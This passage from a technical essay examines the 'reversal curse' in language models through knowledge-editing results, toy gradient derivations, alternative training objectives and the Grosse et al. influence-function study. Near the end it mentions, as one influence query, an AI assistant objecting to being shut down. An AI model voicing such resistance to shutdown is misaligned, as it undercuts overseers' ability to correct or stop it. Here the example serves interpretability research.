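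This argument has two weak points. The first is the inference from how a model stores facts to how it learns them. A model can hold two records of a fact and still update both when it trains on one sentence, just as a library updates both its author index and its title index when a book arrives. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, whereas training adjusts every matrix in every layer at once, so tests of ROME don't show whether training also updates the second record.

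The other weak point is the assumption that the edit changed the original record of the tower's location. Meng and colleagues had evidence that it did. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, and results on reworded prompts were best at the 18th layer, close to where causal tracing had found the decisive states. They took this to confirm where facts are stored. But ROME searches for whatever layer output makes the model produce "Rome". Success shows that the layer can affect the answer, and any layer that can do so could override a fact stored elsewhere. Meng and colleagues also suspected that the middle layers are interchangeable and that any of them could hold any fact.

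If the edit overrode the old record without replacing it, the Paris answers have a different explanation. A single record used for both directions might have survived in another layer, where questions that started from Paris could still reach it. The edit would then be a patch that only the words "Eiffel Tower" activate.

The other informal tests from 2022 make this explanation hard to dismiss, because ROME also failed on prompts that did not reverse the fact. One edit changed the native language of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. The model then answered "English" when the prompt contained her name, but still answered "French" when the prompt identified her through one of her films. An edit to a fact about cheese affected some individual cheeses, such as cheddar, but not "fromage". In a similar test, an edit to a fact about Jeff Bezos carried over only imperfectly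 to "the founder of Amazon".

All of these questions ask for the same object as the edited fact, but they refer to the subject in different ways. The edit depends on a key computed from the subject's name, and the reverse question also omits that name. Together, the examples are at least as much evidence that the editing method is tied to particular words as that models have trouble with order. The Eiffel Tower example alone might have suggested only the trouble with order.

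### Fine-tuning as a fairer test

To test whether ROME's design is to blame, researchers could insert the fact by ordinary fine-tuning, which does not choose where in the model to write it. If a model fine-tuned on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" also fails to answer the reverse question, ROME's design is not the cause. Editing papers nearly always include fine-tuning as a baseline, so the experiment would have taken very little extra work.

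A later version of the paper by Yao and colleagues contains it. They added a test of reversed relations, using mostly one-to-one relations, and a test in which the question refers to the subject by an alias or synonym. The main text of the May 2023 version has neither, so these scores are a check on the early evidence and not something to credit to a forecaster. For GPT-J they were as follows:

| Method | How it introduces the fact | Edited question | Subject under another name | Reverse question |
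|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Ordinary training, but only of the layer that ROME edits | 54.7% | 73.0% | 8.1% |
| MEND | A second network turns the training signal into an edit | 98.2% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| SERAC | An external memory, with a classifier that decides when to use it | 90.2% | 17.8% | 1.3% |
| T-Patcher | One new neuron per fact in the last layer | 97.1% | 96.7% | 33.6% |
| ROME | One new entry in a middle layer | 99.2% | 37.4% | 46.4% |
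| MEMIT | A development of ROME that edits several layers | 99.2% | 27.7% | 47.7% |
| IKE | The new fact and examples in the prompt | 100.0% | 88.8% | 93.0% |

The edited questions come from ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions. The other two columns probably do too, since ROME's score on one-step inferences in the same test matches the first version's figure for ZsRE. But the columns can't be based on exactly the same facts, because the fine-tuned model did better when the subject had a different name than on the edits themselves, which would be very odd if the questions matched.

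Every method that worked through the weights or an external memory did much worse on the reverse question than on the edited one. This repeats claim 2 for six methods with quite different designs, so it is unlikely that each failed for its own unrelated reason. However, only MEND and SERAC scored close to zero, and SERAC's failure is trivial, because the unedited model answers the reverse question if SERAC's classifier does not recognize it as relevant.

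At first sight, the fine-tuned model's trouble seems to be with direction, as the argument requires. The model answered correctly in 73% of cases when the prompt used a new name for the subject, but in only 8% when the question was reversed. ROME, by contrast, had trouble with any prompt that lacked the subject's name.

Yet a model can produce the same contrast while learning almost nothing about the subject. Suppose fine-tuning teaches it to say "Rome" far too often. It will then say "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, or where "the iron tower built by Gustave Eiffel" is, and score well on both. It will get the reverse question wrong, because the answer to that question is the tower.

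Fine-tuning on single facts does something close to this. Meng and colleagues found that their fine-tuned GPT-J gave the new answer for every edit but got nearly 90% of the questions about neighboring subjects wrong. Changing the Eiffel Tower's location, for example, tended to change the model's answers about other Paris landmarks too. Yao and colleagues found that with the lighter form of fine-tuning in the table, the model kept its earlier answers to only 1% of unrelated questions on CounterFact and 37% on ZsRE, which is likely the relevant set here. A model that has changed so many unrelated answers is poorly suited to a test of reversal.

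Restricting fine-tuning to one layer is another problem. Yao and colleagues reasonably did this to save computing time and to compare it fairly with ROME, but it removes much of what distinguishes training from editing. If a second record existed in another layer, neither this form of fine-tuning nor ROME could have updated it.

Berglund and colleagues avoided both problems, and none of the editing baselines used a training set nearly as large or varied as theirs. Training on a single sentence about the Eiffel Tower does little to make a model learn anything beyond that sentence, so even if the model failed to reverse it, more varied training might have produced a much better result.

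### A result that does not fit

The scores for ROME and MEMIT are the most puzzling in the table. Models edited with either method answered nearly half of the reverse questions correctly, although the update equation gives no reason to expect this and the ROME paper calls the edits directional. In the informal tests of 2022, the edited facts never carried over to the reverse question.

GPT-J is unlikely to have learned the answers before it was edited, because each correct answer depends on a fact the team had just made up, and SERAC, which mostly hands such questions to the unedited model, got 1.3%. The scoring may instead have given credit for part of an answer. A model that receives the first half of a long name can earn points by continuing it, without having recalled the name. The formula for accuracy does not settle whether the test worked this way, but MEND's score of zero is hard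 to explain if it did, unless the team evaluated the methods differently. Yao and colleagues offer no explanation that is specific to reversal.

Model size does not account for it either. On GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, ROME scored 49.0% on the reverse questions and MEMIT 49.2%, only slightly more than on GPT-J. Editing several layers instead of one also made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that ROME fails to reverse facts mainly because it edits only one layer.

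If these scores are accurate, they would support claim 2 and count against claim 3 for these two methods, since half of the edits would have carried over. A forecaster who had seen them in the summer of 2023 should have become less confident that one-directional training leaves a model at chance on the reverse question. The early impression that edits do not reverse was stronger than the later measurements justify, at least until someone explains the difference.

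The clearest contrast in the table is between facts in the weights and facts in the prompt. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and places the new fact before the question, together with examples of how to use such facts. With IKE, GPT-J answered 93.0% of the reverse questions and GPT-NeoX answered 96.5%. These models could therefore reverse the relations when the fact was in the prompt, as GPT-3 later did for Berglund and colleagues. For a forecaster, this makes it less likely that the other methods' poor reverse scores came from models failing to understand the questions, and more likely that they came from the way a fact gets into the weights.

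## Could the failure have been worked out from how the models are trained?

Autoregressive models learn facts through their training loss, which was public long before GPT-3, so anyone could have written it out for a sentence in which A comes before B. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) does this for the shortest possible case, a text of two tokens. Training maximizes log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁), the log-probability of A at the start plus that of B after A. No term contains the probability of A given B, so training on "A is B" does not directly train a model to produce A when the prompt contains B.

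This does not fully predict the reversal curse, because a model uses the same weights for many predictions, and a change that makes B more probable after A could also make A more probable after B. Whether it does depends on how the model is built, as a very small example can show.

### A model with four names

Suppose a model knows only four names, A, B, C and D, and has to predict which name follows a given one. Each name x has an input vector v(x), and each name y has an output vector u(y). The score of y after x is the dot product u(y)·v(x), and the model converts scores into probabilities in the usual way:

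P(y | x) = exp(u(y)·v(x)) / Σ exp(u(z)·v(x)), with the sum over all four names z

Let the input vectors be orthonormal (each has length 1 and is at a right angle to the others), and let the output vectors start at zero. Every score is then 0 and every probability is 0.25.

Now train the model on A followed by B. The loss is −log P(B | A), and its gradient with respect to u(y) is (P(y | A) − 1)v(A) if y is B and P(y | A)v(A) otherwise. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts this from each output vector, which gives

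u(B) = 0.75 v(A), and u(A) = u(C) = u(D) = −0.25 v(A)

The input vectors do not move in this step, because their gradient is a combination of output vectors that are still zero.

After A, the name B now scores 0.75 and the other names −0.25, so P(B | A) = e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), or about 0.48. After B, every score is a multiple of v(A)·v(B), which is zero, so P(A | B) is still exactly 0.25.

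Repeating the step moves the output vectors only along v(A) and changes only the length of v(A), so all of them stay at a right angle to v(B). As a result, P(A | B) stays at 0.25 even as P(B | A) approaches 1, which is a small example of claim 3.

The result is exact because the vectors are at right angles, but the reverse direction would still fail if they were not. If v(A) and v(B) had a dot product of 0.2, the same step would lower P(A | B) to 0.24. The probabilities of C and D would fall by the same amount, so A would still be no more probable than a random wrong name.

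The model stores the connection between the two names in its output vector for B, u(B), which now points along the input vector for A. Someone inspecting the vectors could see that B belongs with A. But the model never compares u(B) with the input vectors. When B is the input, the model uses B's input vector, v(B), which training has not changed.

### The same loss with shared vectors

Now suppose each name has a single vector w as both input and output (u = v). The score of y after x is then w(y)·w(x), which is the same in both orders. The four vectors start out orthonormal, so each name would score highest with itself. Each name is therefore left out of its own list of candidates, which makes chance one in three.

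The loss is still −log P(B | A). One step of size 1 moves the vectors for A and B toward each other:

w(A) becomes w(A) + ⅔w(B) − ⅓w(C) − ⅓w(D), and w(B) becomes w(B) + ⅔w(A)

The vectors for C and D each lose ⅓w(A). The score between A and B rises from 0 to 4/3 in both directions. P(B | A) rises from 0.33 to 0.79. P(A | B) also rises, from 0.33 to 0.70, although the loss contains no term for it.

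The failure therefore follows from the training objective only if the weights that lead from A to B are separate from those that lead from B to A.

Some older models of memory had no such separation. In 1988 the engineer Bart Kosko described the bidirectional associative memory, a network that stores pairs of patterns in one matrix. To store a pair (a, b), it adds the product baᵀ to the matrix. Multiplying the matrix by a then recovers b, and multiplying its transpose by b recovers a, provided the network holds few enough pairs and they are not too alike. Because both directions use the same matrix, the network cannot learn a pair in only one order.

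The four-name model with separate vectors makes nearly the same update as Kosko's network, since u(B) gains a multiple of v(A), but Kosko's network can also run its matrix backward. To conclude that recall would run one way, someone who knew in 2022 that a transformer's layers act as key-value memories also had to notice that a transformer multiplies by each of its matrices in only one direction when it produces text.

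### Which case does a transformer resemble?

Using the same vectors for input and output does not ensure that a model learns both directions if a trained matrix stands between input and output, as many do in a transformer. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a model with one such matrix, Θ. Each token has the same fixed vector as input and as output, and the score of y after x is xᵀΘy. In the simplest case, each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The score of y after x is then one entry of Θ, and the score of x after y is the matching entry across the diagonal. Training on x followed by y raises the first entry but not the second.

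Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss that treats both orders alike would have a drawback, since it could teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall".

Their analysis also covers a version of claim 4. The training set contains every pair in both orders except one pair, which appears in only one order. If the vectors are random and have enough dimensions, the loss on the missing sentence stays high however far the training loss falls. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer transformer whose weights start at zero, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction and never exceeds 1/M in the other, where M is the vocabulary size. The proof relies on simplifications, such as three-token sentences and one-token names.

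They then trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. Over ten runs, the model learned its training sentences almost perfectly, but on the 60 reversed sentences left out of training, it did no better on average than a uniform guess. The weights for those sentences stayed close to zero.

All this came out in May 2024, but the simplest case takes only a few lines of algebra, which a forecaster could have done in 2022. It would have supported claim 2 and made claim 3 look plausible. Claim 4 is harder to derive from this algebra. The four-name model cannot learn from other examples that facts are reversible, because its weights for each pair are separate. A deep network trained on billions of sentences might find an internal code that links the two directions, but it is unlikely to find one from 140 example pairs.

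### Explanations that came with the result

Berglund and colleagues briefly offered an explanation in the paper that named the curse. An update on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense for the update to change the representation of B as well, but the gradient is "myopic", meaning that it depends on the model's current prediction of B from A and not on any later need to predict A from B.

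In the four-name model, the gradient is "myopic" because the step that raises P(B | A) is the same whether or not anyone will ever ask about B. That step has no effect on the reverse direction when the vectors are separate, but happens to improve it when they are shared. Berglund and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that their sketch does not rule out a model that has learned, from many examples, to store A and B symmetrically.

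Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internal workings of language models, went further in a comment on the forum post by Berglund and colleagues. He found the result unsurprising. In his view, a model holds a fact in a lookup table that maps input A to output B, and mapping B to A requires a fundamentally different mechanism. He saw no reasonable way for a model to implement a symmetry between the two.

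This explains the curse well, but it is too strong as a claim about what is possible, since shared vectors do implement the symmetry. Someone who replied to Nanda proposed another way, which was to give two equivalent things opposite vectors and treat "is" as multiplication by −1, so that it works in both directions. They admitted that the scheme was not reasonable and would fail with three equivalent things. Nanda's argument is better taken as a judgment about which mechanisms training is likely to find. He based that judgment on research about real models, most of it from before September 2023, so he could have made it earlier. But he already knew the answer when he published this comment, so it is no evidence that he would have given the same answer in advance.

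### Does the argument prove too much?

The loss also has no term for many things that models do learn. In the same-order tests by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-3 handled question wordings absent from training, and Llama-1 followed its instructions on plain questions, although the training set never showed those questions followed by their answers. Someone who assumed that a model learns only what the loss contains would have wrongly predicted failure in both cases.

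The theory of Zhu and colleagues has the same weakness. They prove in a similar way that a one-layer model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate sentences does not learn to go straight from A to C, and they use this to explain why models benefit from writing out intermediate steps. But larger models sometimes combine separate facts without writing anything out. In the discussion of the forum post, Owain Evans, the senior author of the reversal paper, described fine-tuned models that appeared to combine facts from two different training documents, but only if the training set contained at least ten paraphrases of each fact. He noted that the paraphrases probably varied the order of the key words, though he doubted that this alone was enough. Since the theory wrongly predicts chance performance at combining facts, its prediction of chance performance on reversed facts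 deserves less trust.

A narrower argument avoids most of this trouble. A paraphrased question about Daphne Barrington still contains her name, so the model's internal state after reading it should resemble its state during training, and what the model learned to output from that state should carry over. The same happens in the four-name model. If a paraphrase of A has an input vector whose dot product with v(A) is 0.9, then after the single training step the model gives B a probability of 0.45 after the paraphrase, almost as high as the 0.48 after A itself. The training step doesn't help with the reverse question, because that question starts from B and needs A as the output.

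Evans's two-document cases also run forward, from the thing named in the prompt to a fact about it. So the narrower argument predicts that a fact will generalize across wordings and perhaps along chains of facts, but not backward. This matches what Berglund and colleagues found much better than the simple argument from the loss does.

It also requires more evidence. A forecaster would need to know that a model uses the name in the prompt to look up facts, and evidence for this came largely from work on editing and recall between 2020 and 2023. They would also have to assume that training on a sentence that equates "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" with "Uriah Hawthorne" does not lead the two phrases to evoke the same internal state. If it did, the model could get from the description back to the name. The mathematics of the loss does not rule this out.

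### Changing the objective

If the one-way loss is a cause of the curse, a two-way loss should weaken it. People drew this conclusion soon after the result, before experiments had tested it. In the forum discussion, one reader asked why reversing the text during training would not solve the problem. In another comment, the research team predicted that models such as BERT would largely escape the curse because they have to fill in "_ is B" as well as "A is _". Later studies mostly confirmed these predictions, which is some evidence that the argument from the loss can be used to predict results as well as explain them.

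The most direct comparison comes from Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. They used GLM, a family of models that can train either on next-token prediction or on filling in a missing stretch of text with the words on both sides in view. The team fine-tuned two sizes of GLM on the name-first sentences about invented people:

| Model | Objective | Name given, description wanted | Description given, name wanted |
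|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Filling in gaps | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Filling in gaps | 63.3% | 74.0% |

Each pair of rows uses the same model and the same facts. GLM had already learned to fill in gaps during its original training, but it scored zero on reversed questions when it learned the new facts by next-token prediction. This suggests that the objective used when a model learns a fact matters more than the one used in its earlier training. Lv and colleagues also adapted Llama to a gap-filling objective, and its score on reversed questions rose from zero to about 70 points.

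Seeing text on both sides is not enough, however. Kitouni and colleagues tested several objectives on invented pairs of a key and a value, each made of more than one token, and on questions that asked for one when given the other:

| Objective | Key given, value wanted | Value given, key wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, with reversed copies of the text | 100% | 0% |
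| Masked, with a fixed share of tokens hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Masked, with a random share of tokens hidden | 100% | 100% |

The conventional masked model did badly in both directions. One reason is that masking a fixed share of the tokens, such as 15%, seldom hides the whole of a long name. The model may learn to predict "Daphne" when "Barrington" is visible, but that doesn't help when the question contains neither. Masking a random share sometimes hides the entire name, so the model has to predict it from the rest of the sentence.

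Reversed copies failed for a related reason. Reversing the order of every token also puts the name back to front, so the model never practices producing it in its normal order. In the same test, reversing the text while keeping each key and value intact solved the problem. Golovneva and colleagues developed this idea in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), training models on ordinary text together with reversed copies in which names and other chosen phrases kept their normal order. These models did far better on reversal tasks, and for the same amount of original text they also did better than standard models on ordinary tests. The forum reader was therefore right that reversed text would help, but how the text is reversed matters more than the comment suggested.

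Kitouni and colleagues found that training on reversed text can also teach a model to reverse relations that hold in only one direction, such as parent and child. When nothing marked the reversed text as reversed, the model made this mistake 44% of the time. Adding markers around the reversed text reduced the rate to zero. Kassner and colleagues had seen BERT make the same kind of mistake in 2020.

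A better training objective helps less on more realistic material. On 10,000 invented biographies, a model trained to predict hidden tokens, with the share hidden chosen at random, recovered the person's name from a birth date 68% of the time, compared with 0% for a model trained to predict the next token. It needed far more training to do this than to learn the forward direction. On facts from Wikipedia passages, a small model of the first type scored 7.9% in reverse, and a next-token model of the same size scored 4.3%. Mistral 7B, a larger next-token model, scored 5.2%, about the same as before fine-tuning, so the training may have taught it nothing in that direction.

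Changing from next-token to masked training usually also changes which tokens a model can see. To separate these effects, Coda-Forno and colleagues kept the masked training but never hid A, so the model never had to predict it from the rest of the sentence. On the invented celebrities, BERT's score on reversed questions fell from 86.4% to 0%. Gemma, which had read a masked copy of each sentence before the full one, fell from 45.0% to 0%. The same change also led to scores of 0% on two other sets of facts. These models could still use text on both sides, so the difference was their lack of practice in producing A. This is the strongest evidence for the argument from the training loss, although in another experiment a masked model that the team trained from scratch learned to reverse reliably only when the training sometimes hid B as well.

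### Reversal without a reversed target

Practice in producing A from B can make reversal work, but so can other training. Ma and colleagues added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to ordinary next-token training. These sentences train the model to produce "Alice", but from her own name rather than her husband's.

They explain the effect with a one-layer transformer. Gradient descent on such a model favors weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and a rough measure of how complicated it is. A two-by-two table gives the idea, though it leaves out much of their setting. The columns stand for the inputs A and B, and the rows for the outputs A and B:

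| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Output A | 1 | ? |
| Output B | 1 | 1 |

The forward fact puts a 1 in the bottom left, and the two identity statements put 1s on the diagonal. The remaining entry, the reverse fact, is unknown. If it is 0, the nuclear norm is about 2.24. The norm is smallest, exactly 2, if the entry is 1, because the rows are then identical. Without the identity statements, only the bottom-left entry has to be 1, and the norm is smallest if all the others, including the reverse fact, are 0.

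Their proof relies on strong assumptions, one of which is that the vectors for a relation and its inverse point in opposite directions. It shows that training on forward facts alone gives the correct reverse answer no advantage over the other names, but that adding the identity statements makes it score higher than every alternative.

Like the model with shared vectors, this weakens the simple argument, but it does so for ordinary next-token training. The model can learn the reverse fact even though no training sentence leads from B to A. Ordinary documents repeat names constantly, and a forecaster in 2023 could not have known whether such repetition would have a similar effect on a large model. So the lack of a term for A given B made failure the default expectation, but not a certainty.

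### Two entries even when reversal succeeds

Even a model that can reverse a fact may store it twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether models that had learned to reverse facts through masking used a single record for both directions. They compared a model's internal states when it was about to complete a fact in one direction and in the other. The two states were far apart, though one would expect them to be similar if the model had stored the fact once.

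The two directions could still be linked by some fixed operation, as a constant shift links "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman" in some models of word meaning. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues took the difference between a fact's state and its reverse's state, and trained a simple linear classifier to tell such differences from those between unrelated facts. For the version of masked training the team used with Gemma-type models, the classifier did no better than chance. For masked models of the BERT type, it mostly failed to distinguish reversals from other facts about the same subject. The team concludes that the models had probably learned a second entry for the reverse direction, though it can't rule out a nonlinear link.

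Masked diffusion models, which generate text by gradually filling in hidden tokens in any order, suffer less from the reversal curse than autoregressive models do. The usual explanation is that their training on "A is B" includes filling in the blank in "_ is B". But *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that B is to the right of the blank there and to the left of it in the reverse question, "B is _". Nothing in the training objective guarantees that learning to fill in one blank helps with the other.

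The paper's answer again comes from shared weights. In a one-layer model, the support that B gives to A as an answer is a product αY. Y measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of their positions, while α is the attention the model pays to B, which depends on position. Training on "_ is B" raises Y, and the model uses the same Y to answer "B is _". The analysis also finds that attention to B tends to be similar in the two positions, though it has to assume a statistical pattern that nobody has established for practical models. The two directions of the fact remain separate, with one value for how strongly B suggests A and another for how strongly A suggests B, but masked training raises both.

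Editing experiments on large diffusion models also suggest that the two directions of a fact are stored separately. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) traced recall in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. They found that it retrieves a fact from whichever name is visible, using an internal state that also depends on the wording of the relation and the direction of the question. Their editing method therefore takes a single statement and writes one value for the forward direction and another for the reverse. These edits raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream, another diffusion model. Published editors for autoregressive models gain less than three points on the same questions.

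Nanda's idea that each direction of a fact is a separate lookup fits well even with models that can reverse facts. But masked training can create both lookups from one sentence, so a forecaster also had to predict that next-token training would create only one.

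## What did the influence-function study of August 2023 add?

Derivations from the training loss are exact only for very small models, and they don't show how a new training sentence affects a large one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) estimated this effect for four autoregressive models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto posted the paper on 7 August 2023, 45 days before the cut-off. They estimated that a training sentence with the name before the description gives a model almost no help in producing the name from the description.

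### How the estimate works

The most direct way to find out how a text affects a language model's answer is to train the model twice, with and without the text, and compare the results. Doing this for every text in a large model's training data would take too much computation. An influence function estimates the difference from the trained model, without retraining it.

Grosse and colleagues start from a query, which consists of a prompt and a completion. They ask how much the log-probability of the completion would change if the training data contained one more copy of a text z. In slightly simplified notation, their estimate is

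influence(z) = ∇log p(completion | prompt)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's weights.

The last factor, the gradient for the training text, is the direction in which a training step on z would move the weights. The first factor, the gradient for the query, is the direction that would raise the probability of the completion fastest. Training on z makes the completion more likely if the two directions agree and has no effect if they are at right angles, as they are for the reverse question in the four-name model with separate vectors.

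The matrix G measures curvature, or how strongly a change in the weights would alter the model's predictions on other texts. Its inverse discounts changes that would disturb many of those predictions. The damping term λI adds a small positive number to the diagonal, so the inverse always exists.

For example, a model might have only two weights, a query gradient of (1, 1), and a matrix G + λI with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A text with gradient (1, 0) then has an influence of 1/4, and a text with gradient (0, 1) has an influence of 1. Both gradients align equally well with the query gradient, but changing the first weight affects other predictions more, so training would move it less.

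An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the text would multiply the probability of the whole completion by e, or about 2.7. Influences above 0.1, a rise of about 11%, were rare among the queries whose scores the team plotted.

For a model with 52 billion weights, G would have 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns. The team made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of G from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion numbers with two million. A further step corrects the estimated curvature along each direction, which requires storing another million numbers.

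The team applied the formula only to the feed-forward layers and treated all other weights as fixed. They reasoned that these layers hold most of a model's parameters and that Meng and colleagues had located factual knowledge there.

### George Washington and Zorald Pfaff

In one query, Grosse and colleagues paired the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with the completion "George Washington". The most influential texts they found in the training data consistently contained a phrase like "first President of the United States" followed by the name. With the larger models, this was true even though the wording varied a great deal.

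This pattern alone proves little, because a search can only find existing texts, and perhaps most writers mention the office first. The team therefore wrote their own sentences and calculated the influence each would have, without training a model on any of them. They used two invented facts, so the models could not have learned the answers already. In one query, the prompt described the first president of the imaginary Republic of Astrobia, and the completion was his name, Zorald Pfaff. In the other, the prompt named a substance, gleem, and the completion gave its ingredients, hydrogenium and oxium. Facts about real things gave similar results.

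For each fact they compared six groups of sentences. For the president of Astrobia, the results were as follows:

| Sentence | Influence on the answer "Zorald Pfaff" |
|---|---|
| The fact in other words, with the name after the description | Consistently high |
| The description without the name | Near zero |
| The name last, but with the meaning changed | Reduced |
| An unrelated sentence | Near zero |
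| The name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" | Much lower than with the name last |
| The name first, with the rest of the fact deleted | About the same as with the fact included |

The method could detect a relation when the sentence followed the same order as the question. Rewording the fact preserved the influence, while changing its meaning reduced it, so the estimate didn't depend only on shared words. The low scores for sentences with the name first are therefore more informative, because a general inability to detect relations doesn't explain them.

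### The name without the relation

The sentence about Zorald Pfaff still had some influence when the order was flipped. Taken alone, this might look like a small amount of learning in reverse. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) describes the finding roughly as exposure to a fact making both the fact and its reversal more likely.

The last row of the table points to a different explanation. If "Zorald" and "Pfaff" are one token each, the log-probability of the answer is

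log p(Zorald | prompt) + log p(Pfaff | prompt, Zorald)

Any sentence that contains the full name can raise the second term by teaching the model that "Pfaff" follows "Zorald", even if it teaches the model nothing about Astrobia. When Grosse and colleagues deleted the presidency from the flipped sentence and kept the name, the remaining influence stayed essentially the same, so the name alone accounted for it. Similarly, when hydrogenium and oxium came before gleem, deleting the word "gleem" made no difference.

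Berglund and colleagues later compared the correct name with a random one. The model had seen both names in training, so this comparison also controlled for familiarity. Both comparisons separate knowing a name from knowing whose name it is, and in both, the reversed fact had no measurable effect beyond familiarity with the name.

Grosse and colleagues write in their abstract that influence decays to near zero when key phrases swap places. This is accurate for the relation but slightly overstates the drop in the raw scores. Two invented facts are also a small sample, although real facts gave similar results, which makes it less likely that a quirk of these sentences caused the effect.

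### English into Mandarin

The team also tested whether the effect extends beyond short statements of fact. They used an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog as the prompt and its Mandarin translation as the completion. Most of the 100 most influential training texts contained English followed by Mandarin. When the team swapped the two languages in these texts, the influence fell at least tenfold, and some of what remained may have been noise. They report the same trend for models of different sizes.

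The one example they print in full shows a smaller drop:

| Version of the text | Influence |
|---|---|
| English, then Mandarin | 0.116 |
| Mandarin, then English | 0.030 |
| Mandarin only | 0.020 |

In this example, reversing the order reduced the influence by a factor of about four, which supports the general finding but is a poor guide to its size. Subtracting the 0.020 that the Mandarin contributes by itself leaves 0.096 in one order and 0.010 in the other, which is close to the tenfold drop. However, the team describes a different comparison for the full set, and the contributions may not simply add up.

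The selection of texts probably exaggerates the drop as well. The team chose texts with some of the highest scores among millions, and almost any change to a text chosen that way will lower its score. The sentences about Zorald Pfaff don't have this problem because the team wrote them for the test. That makes them better evidence than the translation examples, even though translation is the more impressive ability.

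### A mechanism based on layers

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how a transformer processes text. When a model reads "The first President of the United States was", the lower layers process the words first, and higher layers build more abstract representations from them. The top layers must then form the detailed prediction, "George Washington". Training on this sentence therefore links the description of the president, processed in the lower layers, to his name, produced in the top layers.

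If the sentence begins with "George Washington" instead, the lower layers represent the name and the upper layers learn to predict the office. Unless layers share weights, the model has to represent its input separately from what it is about to predict, so a change to one representation does not directly change the other.

This is the same mechanism as in the four-name model with separate vectors, but for a real architecture. The team also measured influence by layer and found that, for simple factual completions, it was concentrated in the upper layers. That fits the idea that forward training on a fact mainly changes how the model predicts the answer, but the support is weak because the upper layers also deal with exact wording. The team presents the mechanism only as a hypothesis.

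The evidence may also have a gap because the team held the token vectors fixed. Their estimates would therefore exclude any positive influence a flipped sentence had through those vectors. Some language models use the same vectors for input and output tokens, which was enough to make reversal work in the four-name model.

### What a local estimate can miss

An influence function describes a small change near the final weights. The classical theory assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is seldom true of a large model. Earlier studies had found influence functions inaccurate for modern neural networks, partly for this reason. Grosse and colleagues therefore aimed to estimate something more modest, the effect of adding a text while penalizing changes to the weights and to the model's predictions on other texts.

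The study tested EK-FAC against this target on several small networks and on the language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, an older and much slower method. The paper acknowledges that it did not test how closely the target itself matches what happens in real training.

A local estimate can miss what a model learns in reverse. Suppose the score for a reversed answer is the product of two weights, a and b, and both start at zero. The gradient of ab is (b, a), which is (0, 0) at the start, so the estimated influence of every training text on the score is zero. But if training on a forward sentence raises both weights to 0.5, the score rises to 0.25.

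Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to generalize across word orders through nonlinear processes of this kind. Their study therefore did not rule out that actual training would succeed where the estimate predicted failure.

### Larger models and more abstract influence

Another result in the same paper gave some reason to expect this. The most influential texts for the smallest model usually shared little besides words with the query, while those for the largest tended to share its meaning. In one query, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 texts shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but were at best vaguely related to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top 20 included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about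 a man struggling to survive in the desert.

The effect also appeared across languages. The team took the ten most influential English texts for this query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of it. The influence was negligible in the smallest model but grew with model size.

A forecaster could reasonably have inferred that if a larger model can use an English text to answer in Korean, it might also learn to use "A is B" to answer a question about B. Sensitivity to word order would then be a weakness of small models, and claim 4 would be false.

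The results on word order did not follow this trend. Flipped translations lost most of their influence across model sizes. In the sequences that influenced the larger models, the phrase about the presidency still came before Washington's name, even though the surrounding wording varied more. Growing abstraction seems to have helped models recognize different versions of a prompt, but not reverse the order of prompt and answer. Moving from English to Korean may be easier than reversing the order, since a question can produce a similar internal state in both languages.

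### Later tests of the method

Influence functions have performed poorly in some later tests. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. They checked whether the example with the highest influence on a harmful answer was itself harmful. With Llama 2 and an equal mix, three methods were right between 92.5% and 95% of the time. When only 8% of the examples were harmful, the same methods were right at most 7.3% of the time, while a simple comparison of the model's internal states was right 97.7% of the time.

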